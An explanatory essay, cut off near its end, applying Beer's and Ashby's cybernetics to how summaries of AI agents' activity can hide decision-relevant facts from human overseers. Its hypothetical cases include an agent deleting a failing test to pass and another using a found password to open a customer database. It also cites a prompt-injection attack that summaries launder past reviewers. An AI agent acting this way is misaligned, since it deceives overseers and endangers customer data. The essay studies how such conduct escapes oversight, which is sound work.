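# What is lost when AI activity is summarised for human overseers: Stafford Beer's transducer principle

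## What is a transducer, and what did Stafford Beer require of one?

Stafford Beer (1926–2002) was a British consultant and operational researcher who founded management cybernetics, the study of how organisations regulate themselves. He used the engineering term "transducer" for anything that translates information from one form into another as it crosses a boundary in an organisation, such as an interpreter, a sales form or a dashboard. One of his principles requires a transducer to be able to express every distinction that the channel leading to it can carry. Beer had companies and governments in mind, but people who oversee AI systems also depend on transducers, since they often learn what those systems did from a summary.

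Suppose a software company sets forty AI agents to work on its billing system one morning. (An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by reading files, running commands and sending messages, with little help from a person.) By evening the agents have taken 12,000 actions, and the full record of their commands, messages and outputs runs to 3,000 pages. Another language model reads the record and writes a one-page summary for the supervisor. She learns that 38 of the 40 tasks are complete, that all tests pass, and that two agents are waiting for access to a server. She approves the work.

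In a made-up case, one of 38 agents made its test pass by deleting the part that failed. Another found a password in an old file and used it to open a customer database unrelated to its task. Nothing in the overseer's summary was false, but it used the same word, "complete", for work she was right to approve and for work she would have stopped.

### Variety and Ashby's law

Beer measured how much a system can express by its variety, a term he took from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early cybernetician. A system's variety is the number of distinguishable states it can be in. *The Viable System Model* (Hilder, 1995), a set of teaching slides on Beer's work, gives three simple examples: a light switch has a variety of two, a single-digit display ten, and a three-digit display a thousand. Ashby also used the word for the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits, which gives the switch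 one bit and the three-digit display about ten. Bits are convenient because they can be added across separate parts, instead of multiplying the parts' numbers of states.

The number of states a system has depends on the observer. Hilder points out that a dimmer that turns smoothly has, for practical purposes, as many states as the eye can tell apart. A switch connected to a dead bulb no longer has two states.

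Ashby used variety to work out what a regulator needs. A regulator is anything that tries to keep outcomes within bounds. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989; first published 1984) retells the argument. If a regulator faces twelve kinds of disturbance, and each leads to a different outcome when the response is the same, then with only one response there will be twelve outcomes. Two responses can at best reduce that to six, and the regulator needs twelve to always achieve the desired outcome. A regulator therefore needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances requiring different responses, which is the law of requisite variety.

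What a regulator can find out matters just as much as the responses it has, though Ashby's law is usually explained in terms of responses. A caretaker with twelve doors, each with its own lock, needs twelve keys, but having twelve keys is not enough. They have to be the right ones, and he has to know which door he is standing at. If the only message he ever gets is "a door is locked", twelve keys are no more use to him than one.

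Critics told Beer that the law was a tautology. He replied that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong. When others said the law was too obvious to state, he asked why managers constantly act as if it were false. His examples were tax law that cannot keep up with the ways of evading it, and police procedures that cannot keep up with crime. His reply is fair, but in making it he concedes that the law is a matter of counting and that nobody could refute it by observation. It therefore supports a conclusion about a particular case only if somebody has done the count.

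### Attenuation and amplification

Managers never have as many responses as the world has states. Beer concluded that they must reduce the variety that reaches them (which he called attenuation), increase the variety of their own responses (amplification), or do both.

In *The Falcondale Collection*, Beer classed market research as a very strong attenuator. People in a market differ in far more ways than a firm can respond to, and the research reduces those differences to a few groups that the firm can aim at. He said most people take market research for an amplifier because it brings in knowledge. Advertising, by contrast, is an amplifier. These remarks are informal. LJMU's *The Falcondale Collection*, the catalogue entry of the university that keeps the recordings, describes nine tapes of conversation with a small group in a Welsh hotel.

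Beer also told the group that for thirty years he had challenged audiences to name a management technique that neither attenuates nor amplifies, and that nobody had succeeded. This is weak evidence for the distinction, because two labels that fit everything will not predict much. It can also be unclear which label applies. Beer had called just-in-time purchasing an attenuator, and when one listener suggested it might be an amplifier, he disagreed but allowed that there was "no school book answer". The labels are useful mainly because they make a manager ask what a given form or meeting does to the variety passing through it.

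Hilder stresses that an attenuator selects some aspects of a signal and discards others, and that the choice of what is relevant inevitably depends on values. A frog's eye, for example, tracks flies very well but is useless for looking at paintings. Natural selection shaped that attenuator, but many attenuators in organisations arise because nobody thought about them, and Hilder quotes Beer's warning that "the lethal variety attenuator is sheer ignorance".

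In a 1964 lecture that he reprinted with the paper, Beer used factory accounts as an example of a deliberate attenuator. Accountants know that a factory's three shifts behave differently, but they cost production as if the shifts were alike, using only their total output. This cuts the number of figures by two thirds, but no one can recover what each shift did from the total. Beer accepted such losses provided that the choice was "deliberate rather than accidental" and that people remembered it as a limitation.

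### The Viable System Model and its four principles

The Viable System Model, which Beer developed over some thirty years, is his account of what any organisation needs to survive on its own. The part relevant here has three elements: an operation that does the work, the management of that operation, and the environment in which the work takes place. Four arrows connect them, one in each direction between management and operation and one in each direction between operation and environment.

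The same pattern repeats at each level. Beer illustrated this at Falcondale with national defence, whose operations are the army, the navy and the air force. The army in turn has its own management and its own operations, such as infantry, tanks and artillery, and the artillery divides again in the same way. A report that reaches the top has therefore crossed a boundary at every level.

The environment has far more variety than the operation, and the operation has far more than its management. Beer remarked that a works manager does not record the blue eyes of the worker on machine number six. But eyes become important once somebody starts using welding equipment, and nobody can be sure in advance which details will be relevant.

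In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) Beer set out four principles of organisation, which the later paper reprints.

The first principle is that the varieties of management, operation and environment tend to become equal as they spread through an institution, and that designers should ensure this happens with the least damage to people and at the least cost. Hilder treats the principle as a guide to design, not a law of nature, but it opens with a factual claim that some sort of balance comes about whatever anybody intends. For example, a supervisor who cannot follow forty agents will reach a balance by ignoring most of what they do.

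The second principle is that each of the four channels must be able to carry more relevant information in a given time than its source produces in that time. A channel is a route by which information passes between two parts of an organisation. Beer added at Falcondale that the receiver sets the capacity. An advertiser could practically fit the Bible on a page of *The Times*, but the page's capacity would be nil because nobody would read it. The same goes for a chief executive's memo announcing a policy. In the billing case, the supervisor could have asked for the whole raw record, but reading one day of it would have taken her more than eighty hours, at 400 words a page and 240 words a minute.

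Information changes form whenever it crosses a boundary, and a transducer is whatever makes the change. Beer's third principle requires the transducer's variety to be "at least equivalent" to the variety of the channel. Even the smallest version of the model has four arrows, each leaving one element and entering another. That makes eight crossings, and Beer marked a transducer at each.

The fourth principle is that the other three must hold continuously, "without hiatus or lags". Beer had sat on many boards that met each month to review the previous month's figures, and he thought those figures came too late to act on. He wanted reports that would show a process starting to become unstable while there was still time to correct it.

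### Three places where requisite variety applies

The one novelty Beer claimed for himself was that requisite variety applies in three distinct places: the blocks of variety (the stock of states or responses that management, operation and environment each have), the channels between them, and the transducers at the boundaries. The first three principles cover these in order.

According to Beer, Ashby thought his law was mainly about channel capacity, probably because he had derived it from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Ashby accepted that the law applied to transducers, which he regarded as one aspect of transmission, but he was not convinced that it could apply to the blocks themselves. Beer thought Ashby had underrated his own discovery and, because Ashby was a psychiatrist, used psychiatry to argue the point.

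Mental illnesses have very high variety, since perhaps no two patients ever had exactly the same syndrome. Psychiatrists have responded with a vast number of names, counting the qualifiers they attach to terms such as schizophrenia, so their channels and transducers are rich. But Beer could list only a handful of treatments: psychoanalysis, convulsive therapy, tranquillisers, deep narcosis and surgery. However finely a psychiatrist describes a patient, the patient receives one of these few treatments, so the extra names do not help to manage the illness. Because the shortage is in a block, improving a channel or a transducer will not fix it.

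The reverse failure also occurs, and Beer said Ashby liked to point it out. Planners can invent any number of strategies for a firm or an economy, but they are useless if the channels and transducers cannot convey them.

Ashby died in 1972, so this account of the disagreement is Beer's, including the guesses at Ashby's reasons. Beer seems to be right that adding words to a report cannot make up for a lack of ways to respond to it. But his example relies on a narrow idea of what a diagnosis is for. A diagnosis that does not change the treatment may still tell a family what to expect, or help researchers find a new treatment. A distinction that nobody can act on now can become useful once someone has a new way to respond.

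How much detail the supervisor in the billing case can use depends on what responses she has. If she can only approve the day's work or reject all of it, a page that sorts the agents' conduct into fifty categories helps her little more than one that sorts it into two. A page that was detailed enough for that choice may be too coarse once she can also revoke a password, restore a deleted test or send a single task back.

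### What Beer counted as a transducer

Beer said little about transducers, and most of the detail comes from the last part of the Falcondale session. In one of the three examples he gave there, a Chinese speaker with an enormous vocabulary comes to explain the secrets of the universe to people who know no Chinese. Speaker and listeners each have plenty of variety, but nothing passes between them because there is no transducer.

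In another of Beer's examples, Julio Sanguinetti, the president of Uruguay, asked for daily figures on things like bus tickets, milk and electricity because they moved before the official indicators did. He could tell from the electricity figures that people were going back to work, about nine months before the newspapers reported that his policies had succeeded. A listener asked why Sanguinetti had not told the country. Beer answered that he had, but the press was the transducer, and it was busy with its own concerns.

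The longest story comes from Beer's early days in the steel industry. His company received only orders from its salesmen and also wanted estimates of, for instance, each customer's reliability and future orders. The salesmen said this would take time, so the company enlarged the sales force by a fifth, which in Beer's terms increased the capacity of the channel. Beer then went out with Tom, reputedly the firm's best salesman. They called on customers in the morning and spent the afternoon on a beach, where Tom filled in the new forms. When Beer asked how he knew the answers, Tom said, "I'm just making it up". Clerks at head office punched the figures onto cards and shelved them, and the salesmen had soon discovered that nobody knew what to do with them.

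Beer called this "quite precisely" a failure in the transducer. He later got the system to work, but by then the salesmen were sure that nobody used their forms, and they went on sending rubbish. He compared the delay to the refractory period of a nerve cell, which must recover after firing before it can fire again. This is one anecdote, decades old when he told it, but it shows an effect that the wording of the third principle leaves out. People notice when nobody reads their reports, and the reports then get worse, so a failure at the boundary can also spoil the information sent to it.

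The three examples describe different problems. In the first, there is no translator. The Uruguayan press could translate well but chose other subjects. The clerks in the steel company translated every form onto a card, but there was nobody the cards could influence. Beer could treat all three as problems of transduction because he defined information as "what changes us" and considered anything less to be data. By that definition, a transducer succeeds only when the receiver can act differently.

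SCiO's *transduction* (2013), a British systems group's notice for a talk on the subject, calls transduction "not fully explored" in Beer's work. It adds that he dealt mainly with exchanges between people, whereas information systems now handle much of the description that crosses boundaries. A notice for a talk is weak evidence, and the speaker was a consultant with an interest in the gap, but the complaint fits Beer's texts, which give the third principle a single sentence.

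### AI agents, summarisers and overseers

Beer's terms carry over to the oversight of AI agents as follows.

| Beer's term | In a factory | In the oversight of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The market | The software, customers and networks that the agents affect |
| Operation | The production lines | The agents at work |
| Management | The works manager | The overseer: a person with the duty and the power to judge and correct the agents' conduct |
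| Channel | Production returns, memos | The route from the raw record to the overseer, and from her instructions back to the agents |
| Attenuator | One total for three shifts | The choice of what a report leaves out |
| Amplifier | A project team | Standing rules, permissions, and programs that check on the agents for her |
| Transducer | An order form, a punched card | A dashboard, or the summariser: the person, program or model that turns raw records into a shorter report |

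An agent's own account of what it did is a self-report, and so is what Tom was writing on the beach.

Beer might have objected to applying his work to AI. He wrote about organisations of people, and at Falcondale he said that "you don't have organisations of computers", because any organisation, followed down far enough, ends in people. In the paper, though, he allowed that the theory of viable systems might deal with "entirely inanimate systems such as computer-based communication networks". AI agents do fit badly with his requirement that each operation be a viable system in its own right, capable of independent existence, since an agent vanishes when somebody ends its process. The principles about channels and transducers do not need this assumption. They concern how the number of states on one side of a boundary compares with the number that can be expressed on the other, and that comparison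 is the same whether a salesman or a language model produced the states.

Read literally, the third principle forbids summaries, because if a transducer must match the variety of its channel, one page can never stand in for 3,000. Beer avoided this contradiction by giving attenuators and transducers separate places in his diagram. Somebody first decides what to drop, and the transducer must then carry everything that remains. The accountants who added up three shifts worked in that order. A summarising model drops material and rewords the rest in a single pass, so nobody can separate the intended losses from the accidental ones.

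A transducer can have an enormous variety and still not be good enough. Suppose the supervisor's page marked each of the forty tasks as complete, waiting or failed. The page could take 3 to the power of 40 forms, about 12 quintillion, or 63 bits, but she could not tell a repaired fault from a deleted test in any of them. The page would lack one of the decision-relevant distinctions she needs, which are the differences between two situations that should lead her to act differently.

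She knows that one page must leave out much of what was in 3,000. Beer explained in his 1964 lecture why knowing this is little help. People can be quite aware that their picture of a large system is incomplete, he said, "without having the faintest idea of the character of the knowledge that is missing".

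## How much can be lost at a boundary before oversight fails?

Beer's requirement that transducers lose nothing applies only after somebody has decided which distinctions to drop, so it leaves open how much a manager can safely drop. That depends less on the amount than on whether the dropped distinctions would have changed what she does.

### Summaries merge situations

A summary is usually a many-to-one mapping, meaning that it assigns the same report to many possible situations. Beer's accountants, for example, costed a factory's three shifts as one. If each shift can produce any whole number of tonnes from 0 to 100, there are 1,030,301 possible combinations of output but only 301 possible totals. A total of 150 tonnes might come from three shifts of 50, from shifts of 100, 50 and 0, or from any of 7,649 other combinations.

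Whether this does any harm depends on what the reader of the total has to decide. If she is deciding how many lorries to book, she needs the same number for all 7,651 combinations, but the total is useless for deciding which foreman needs help, because that answer depends on the combination. So a summary is harmless for a given set of decisions when it never merges two situations that need different responses. If it merges even one such pair, she will respond to both in the same way and get at least one wrong.

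Merging can also happen at the receiving end. *Quantity of Variety*, a web summary of a chapter by Ashby, repeats his example of a semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions. This gives 64 signals, but a distant observer who cannot tell the left arm from the right can distinguish only 36. Similarly, an overseer who does not know what a log entry means can miss distinctions that the log records.

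*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) applies this test to the records that AI agents leave. A reader can answer a yes-or-no question from a record only if the record's contents determine the answer. In one case, agent A is permitted to read a deal room that holds confidential information, and agent B is permitted to send messages to a trading desk. Both do so. The question is whether anything B sent came from what A had read. A log that records only actions and permissions looks the same either way, so no reader can answer the question from it.

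Janssen argues that the record would need two additions. One is labels that sort events into the categories the question is about, such as "confidential source". The other is the relation that determines the answer, in this case that one message derived from one document. Janssen claims that these are necessary but not sufficient, since a record can have both and still be false or incomplete. The argument rests on four constructed cases. An experiment with three panels of experts is planned, but the July 2026 report gives no results. Janssen also concedes that the criterion would be trivial if records in use already had both features. The logic holds regardless, and it means that even an unsummarised record can fail to distinguish situations an overseer needs to tell apart.

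### The bound

Information theory puts a number on the damage. The argument needs four quantities, each of which can vary from one occasion to the next:

- D, the disturbance: the situation that actually arose, such as what an agent did in one run.
- S, the report that reaches the overseer.
- R, the response she chooses.
- E, the outcome.

The entropy H(D) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the situation D before anyone has observed it. For n equally likely situations, it is log₂ n. In general, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all situations, where p is the probability of each. H(D|R) is the average uncertainty about D that remains for someone who knows the response R. The difference, I(D;R) = H(D) − H(D|R), is the mutual information. It measures how closely the response tracks the situation, and is zero for an overseer who approves everything.

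Good oversight should make H(E) small. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, explained why with a choice between two water baths. He would test each for a day against similar disturbances and buy the one whose temperature record gave him no information about the heat or cold that had reached it. (A bath that stays constantly at the wrong temperature would also have zero entropy, so a small H(E) is necessary for good regulation but does not guarantee it.)

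The proof makes two assumptions. The first, *distinct outcomes*, is that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. The second, *no other channel*, is that the overseer's response depends on the disturbance only through the report. The bound then follows in five steps.

1. Fix the response. Because outcomes are distinct, anyone who knows the outcome can work out the disturbance, and the reverse. The two uncertainties are therefore equal: H(E|R) = H(D|R).
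2. Learning the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R).
3. By the definition of mutual information, H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R). Therefore H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).
4. The response cannot contain more information about the disturbance than the report does: I(D;R) ≤ I(D;S). This is the data processing inequality. To prove it, add up what S and R jointly reveal about D in two different orders, which gives I(D;S) + I(D;R|S) = I(D;R) + I(D;S|R). With no other channel, R adds nothing once S is known, so I(D;R|S) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(D;S) must be at least as large as I(D;R).
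5. The report cannot reveal more about the disturbance than it contains: I(D;S) ≤ H(S). A report that can take n forms has an H(S) of at most log₂ n.

Together, these give H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(S). If the disturbance has six bits of entropy and the report has three, at least three bits of uncertainty must remain in the outcome, however skilled the overseer is. A second model that rewrites the summary cannot restore what the first one dropped, so further layers of reporting can raise the minimum uncertainty but cannot lower it.

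Ashby reached the same bound without treating the report separately. He wrote it as H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R), where the last two terms are the negative of the mutual information. Having many responses is therefore not enough. If the overseer picks hers at random, H(R|D) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and she achieves nothing. She does best when the situation fully determines her response. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

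One of Ashby's exercises describes an insect whose optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each able to carry 20 bits a second. He asks whether that is enough to defend the insect against ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. The nerve can carry 2,000 bits a second and the dangers amount to at most 10, so it has enough capacity. But if the nerve carried only information about the colours of flowers, the insect still couldn't defend itself. The capacity bound can therefore show that oversight must fail, but not that it will succeed.

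### When the assumptions fail

The assumption that different disturbances produce different outcomes under the same response is often false, and this helps the overseer. A tortoise's shell turns many different blows into the same negligible disturbance without the tortoise having to do anything. Ashby allowed for such cases by showing that if k disturbances share each outcome under any one response, the minimum falls by log₂ k bits. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on the principle, calls this reduction buffering and labels it K. Withdrawing a permission from an AI agent has the same effect. If the agent has no way into the customer database, a password left in an old file makes no difference to the outcome, and the overseer does not need to know about it.

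The assumption that the overseer has no other channel is false whenever she learns something from elsewhere, for instance by auditing the raw record or taking a call from an angry customer. The bound still applies, but S must then stand for everything she learns, not just the summary.

It also matters whether the supervisor learns of a problem before or after it affects the outcome. In Ashby's example, a thermostat cannot detect someone bringing a cold flask to put in the water, so it reacts only once the temperature has begun to drop. A supervisor who hears about her agents only through outages and complaints is regulating by error in the same way. Ashby pointed out that this kind of regulation cannot be perfect, because the better it works, the less information about disturbances reaches the regulator through the outcome. A month without outages or complaints might mean that the agents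 behaved well or that the harm has not yet shown up.

### Sixty-four situations and eight responses

Suppose that in each run an agent works on one of eight parts of the billing system and behaves in one of eight ways, and that the 64 possible situations are equally likely. The behaviours include repairing a fault properly, deleting a test and using a password it was never given. The right response depends only on the behaviour. In these three cases, the overseer should approve the repair, restore the test or revoke the password. The 64 situations therefore fall into eight classes of eight, and each class needs its own response.

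The situation has six bits of entropy, but the overseer needs only the three that identify the class. Two designers each build her a dashboard that can show eight values. One dashboard shows the agent's conduct, and the other shows which part of the system the agent worked on.

| What the overseer sees | Information about the situation | Information about the right response | How often she can be right |
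|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 3 bits | 3 bits | Always |
| Part of the system | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1 time in 8 |
| Both | 6 bits | 3 bits | Always |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 time in 8 |

The dashboard that shows conduct omits half the information, but nothing that matters for the overseer's decisions. The dashboard that shows the part of the system is equally detailed and accurate, but it is no more useful than a blank screen because each of its values covers one situation from every class. Adding it to the conduct dashboard doubles the information without improving any decision.

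The bound is the same for both dashboards when D stands for the whole situation. Eight situations share each outcome, so K is three bits and the minimum is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0. The bound differs if we replace D with C, the class that determines the right response, and use the information each report carries about C. The minimum is then 3 − 3 = 0 for the conduct dashboard and 3 − 0 = 3 bits for the other, which is the uncertainty of eight equally likely outcomes. The important quantity is therefore how much information a report carries about decision-relevant distinctions, which cannot be determined from its length or level of detail.

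Real reports will usually lie between these extremes. A dashboard with eight values might use two of its three bits to sort the eight kinds of conduct into four pairs, and the third to show which half of the system the agent worked on. The overseer would be right only half the time, because she couldn't tell the two kinds in each pair apart. She would do no better with a perfectly aligned eight-value dashboard if there were sixteen equally likely classes, each needing its own response. A designer can fix the misaligned dashboard by changing what its eight values represent, but distinguishing sixteen classes requires a report with more values.

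### Rare faults

The 64 situations were equally likely, but serious faults tend to be rare. If a fault occurs in one run out of 1,000, the entropy of whether it occurred is −0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999, or about 0.011 bits per run. If half of all runs start before noon, a note of whether a run started before or after noon carries 1 bit, nearly 90 times as much.

A summariser told to preserve as much information as possible, with room for only one of these facts, would therefore keep the starting time and drop the fault. Even if the designer never thought about entropy, the same tends to happen whenever people judge summaries by how much of the record a reader could reconstruct on average. A reader who always assumes there was no fault will be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

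The bound has this weakness too, since leaving the fault out raises the minimum entropy of the outcome by no more than 0.011 bits. Ashby had wanted to avoid such averages. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* quotes a passage from his journal in which he explains that he introduced variety to get away from Shannon's entropies because he wanted "something I can count". A count gives every state the same weight, however rarely it occurs. The fault and the starting time each have a variety of two, so a count includes the fault but makes it look no more important than the starting time.

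Rate-distortion theory, another branch of information theory that Shannon founded, accounts for how serious each error is. Somebody first assigns a number, called the distortion, to each combination of what happened (D) and what the receiver took to have happened (Y), with higher numbers for worse errors. The theory then gives the smallest amount of information per run that can keep the average distortion below a chosen limit. This amount is the minimum of I(D;Y) over all ways of producing Y from D that respect the limit.

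The result depends heavily on the table. Suppose first that every mistake, whether a missed fault or a false alarm, counts as one unit. For a fault with probability p and a tolerated error rate q, no higher than p, the theory requires h(p) − h(q) bits per run, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. If the designer tolerates one error in 1,000 runs, q equals p and the requirement is zero bits, because a report that always reads "no fault" meets the standard without anyone looking at the runs.

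Now suppose that a missed fault costs $50,000, and that a review costs $20 and always catches the fault. Without any information about which runs contain the fault, the overseer can skip every review, at an average cost of $50 a run, or review every run, at $20 each. If she can reliably tell from the report which runs contain the fault, she can review only those, at an average cost of 2 cents a run. The 0.011 bits about the fault are therefore worth nearly $20 a run to her, while the full bit about the starting time is worth nothing. Mentioning the fault only when it occurs adds one line to the report in one run out of 1,000.

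This is a better way to judge a summary than average information, but someone has to fill in the table. A kind of fault that nobody has imagined has no row in it, so under the theory the relevant details have no value. Beer's works manager would likewise have seen no value in knowing the colour of a worker's eyes before anybody took up welding. An average can also be the wrong thing to limit when a single miss would be irreversible. A designer might then cap the probability of missing the fault, however many false alarms result.

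### Must oversight match everything the agents do?

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose a formal requirement for companies that deploy AI agents. The framework combines control theory, complex adaptive systems, supervisory cybernetics and engineering operations, and its cybernetics part uses Ashby's law. They claim that human oversight without technical help "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially while the variety of a human mind is fixed.

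They first write the law as H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where O is the oversight system and A the agents' behaviour. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never exceed the entropy of either. The inequality cannot serve as a requirement, because every oversight system satisfies it, even one that always does the same thing, for which both sides are zero.

Telukunta and colleagues use a different working version, V_human × G ≥ V_agents. V_human is the variety of the human overseers, G is the gain they get from tools such as automated triage, tiered escalation and summaries, and V_agents is the agents' peak variety. Telukunta and colleagues describe the condition as falsifiable and want companies to treat any shortfall as a "hard deployment blocker".

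Unlike the entropy version, this inequality can be violated, but an overseer can violate it and always be right, or satisfy it and usually be wrong. The overseer with eight responses and 64 situations needs a gain of eight to satisfy it. If she can see the agents' conduct, she is always right without any gain, because the other differences between situations do not affect what she should do. If she gets the dashboard that shows parts of the system, its reduction of 64 situations to eight values would count as a gain of eight, yet she is right only one time in eight.

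There are two mistakes here. The first is to count all of the agents' variety instead of only the behaviour "requiring regulation". Telukunta and colleagues limit H(A) in this way when they introduce the entropy version, but they omit the limit from the working version, where variety grows with every extra agent and tool. The second mistake is to count a summary as gain. A summary saves the overseer time, which may let her use more of her responses, but by the data processing inequality it cannot give her information that the record lacked, and it may remove information she needs. The paper describes an attack in which this happens. A document containing hidden instructions misleads one agent, which misleads others, and the behavioural summaries that reach the human reviewers "launder the manipulation" past them.

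Their claim about fixed human variety also needs qualifying. Forty agents with eight kinds of conduct each have 2 to the power of 120 joint states, too many for anyone to hold in mind. But if the right response to each agent depends only on that agent, the overseer can make forty decisions of three bits each, one after another. She is then limited by how many decisions she can make in a day. The growth in variety is harder to handle when agents interact, as in Janssen's deal room, where two permitted actions would be a breach only in combination. Forty agents form 780 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. How many of those pairs ever need their own response is an empirical question.

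The paper's evidence does not settle how much can be lost before oversight fails. Telukunta and colleagues sorted 62 documented failures of AI agents, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments by the four parts of their framework. They judged that a supervisory mechanism was involved in 69 per cent of the failures, but was the primary mechanism in only two. Language models first sorted the failures and the first author settled disagreements, so the figures depend partly on the framework they are meant to support. None of the three studies measured V_human, G or V_agents. The findings suggest that oversight often plays a part when agents fail, but the same incidents would have occurred if the supervisor had plenty of variety and the wrong dashboard.

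### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's idea "a limited tautology" and not a generally applicable law. He argues that treating it as an empirical truth means ignoring many phenomena that contradict it, and may lead controller designers to miss options. He accepts it as one strategy among others for certain situations.

Ashby had anticipated Beer's reply that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and is no more about machines than is the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. A few pages later he applied it to Hitler, saying that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man and that the future would have to test whether this was true. The two remarks are consistent because nobody could refute the inequality, but someone could well refute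 the claim that a dictator is a channel with one man's capacity, for example by pointing to officials who regulate on his behalf without waiting for his orders.

For overseers too, the bound must be right if its assumptions hold, so all the risk lies in the assumptions and the choice of what to count. Beer's other reply, that managers constantly act as if the law were false, is more useful here. Managers cannot break the law, but they can expect results it rules out, such as correct decisions about sixteen kinds of conduct from a dashboard with eight possible values.

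Dewhurst still has a point about missed options. *The Law of Requisite Variety* advises always trying to maximise one's own variety, since the possible disturbances are unlimited. Someone who follows that advice will hire more reviewers and build more detailed dashboards. Ashby's buffering term shows that one can also make more disturbances harmless. For example, blocking an agent's access to the customer database may take less work than describing to a supervisor every way the agent could misuse it.

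### Can anyone count variety?

A more practical objection is that nobody can count the states of anything large. *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, an essay on a personal website, gives the example of citizens who are each either rich or poor and either communist or capitalist, so each has four possible states. It then raises the question of how much variety a nation of a million citizens has. The essay criticises Ashby's measure for ignoring populations and treats the variety of a large business as impossible to calculate.

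The number of states the nation can be in depends on what the observer needs to know. For somebody who must deal with each citizen individually, there are 4 to the power of a million possible states, or two million bits. For a finance minister who needs only the number of people in each of the four groups, there are about 170 quadrillion possible sets of figures, or 57 bits. A 57-bit report could therefore tell the minister everything she needs and still be useless to a tax inspector, who needs to know about individual citizens.

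Neither number would be so easy to find for a real organisation. Ashby suggested a way to estimate how much variety in the disturbances needs a response, using the capacity of controls that have already proved sufficient. In another of his exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds and choose one of fifty rudder positions every second, a total of about 6.3 bits a second. Since experience shows that this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, the gusts, shoals and traffic that need different responses cannot normally amount to more than that, even though the sea has vastly more states. The method requires a record of success, which people who oversee new kinds of AI agent do not have.

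Beer mostly needed to compare variety rather than count it. If an operation has more variety than its management, management must attenuate that variety, but the comparison does not show whether a particular report has left out the wrong things.

A report is inadequate if it describes two situations the same way when they call for different responses. The billing supervisor's page did this by using "complete" both for a repaired fault and for a deleted test. That one pair shows the page was inadequate, whatever the variety of the 3,000 pages behind it. Showing that a report is adequate is harder, because someone would have to check all the situations that call for different responses, and for AI agents that list may never be complete.

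## Who decides what a report leaves out?

The billing supervisor's page uses "complete" for good and bad work alike because of choices several people made, some long before the agents ran. Nobody decided on that result, and most of these people were thinking about something else.

### From the agent's action to the supervisor's screen

An agent found a password in an old file and used it to open the customer database. The table traces that action to the supervisor's page. Its other details are invented.

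| Stage | What became of the database login | Who made the choice | Did they know what it would hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The log lists the files the agent opened and the systems it logged in to, but not where it got the password | The software vendor's engineers, through a default setting | No |
| Categories | The task tracker has three statuses: complete, waiting and failed | A project manager, back when people did the work | No |
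| Summarising | The prompt asks for progress and obstacles, and the login was neither | A developer wrote the prompt, and another company trained the model | Partly |
| Threshold | An alert goes out when an agent opens more than 1,000 customer records, and this one opened 40 | The security team | Yes |
| Layout | Completed tasks are at the top, and a list of systems used is behind a link | A designer | Partly |
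| Reading | The supervisor checked that the work was on schedule and did not open the link | The supervisor | Partly |

The early choices do the most lasting damage. If the log does not record where the password came from, nothing later in the chain can restore that fact, but if the page layout hides it, the supervisor can find it with a click. The vendor's engineers, who do not know her, therefore have more power over what she can learn than the designer of her page does.

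The effect of training is the hardest to trace. The developer can reread the prompt, but no document lists what the model learned to leave out during training. The company that trained the model influenced what it tends to mention, for example by rewarding summaries that human raters liked. If the raters preferred short, confident summaries, the model may write them even when the prompt asks for doubts and exceptions.

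The supervisor had more influence than the last row shows. She asked every evening whether the work was on schedule, and the developer wrote the prompt to answer that question. If she had regularly asked which systems the agents had entered, the summary would probably have covered that too.

### Deliberate, and remembered as a limitation

Beer's condition is that a simplification be deliberate and that people remember it as a limitation. Of the choices in the table, only the security team's threshold was clearly deliberate. A lower threshold had set off too many false alarms, so the team accepted that small intrusions would go unreported. But the second part of the condition is not met if the supervisor sees "no alerts" and concludes that no agent touched customer data.

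The tracker's three statuses were harmless when people did the work, because if a programmer had broken into a database, the security team or the police would have handled it outside the task list. The default log setting is the kind of attenuation Beer considered lethal, because information was lost through ignorance, without anyone deciding that the loss was acceptable.

His condition is useful but limited. A deliberate choice can still be wrong, and the person who needs to remember what the report omits often didn't make the choice. The security team could note on the page that alerts cover only large intrusions, but nobody could note every omission, because the list would be as long as the record.

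### Conclusions without their evidence

The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described a related loss in *Organizations* (1958), which they called uncertainty absorption. It happens when someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on only the inferences. The receiver can then judge a conclusion only by how much she trusts its source, which gives the source influence over what the rest of the organisation takes to be true.

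"Complete" is an inference of this kind. The summariser reduced its evidence, such as passing tests and an agent's statement that it had finished, to one word. Suppose this evidence makes each of the 38 tasks 95 per cent likely to be finished. On average, about two will then be unfinished, and if the errors are independent, there is only a 14 per cent chance that all 38 are finished. The supervisor reads "38 complete" and sees none of this doubt. If she copies the number into a monthly report, her own manager will not know that there were tests.

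According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, decision-makers who are not told how strong the evidence is must guess, and if they guess wrong, the experts have failed them. Some experts leave out their uncertainty because they feel that stating it would suggest more precision than they have. But a report has to leave out some of the evidence, because a supervisor who went back to it for every conclusion would be redoing the work herself.

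### One scoring choice and three results

A single inference can determine the headline result of a whole evaluation. In June 2026 METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR's usual headline figure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

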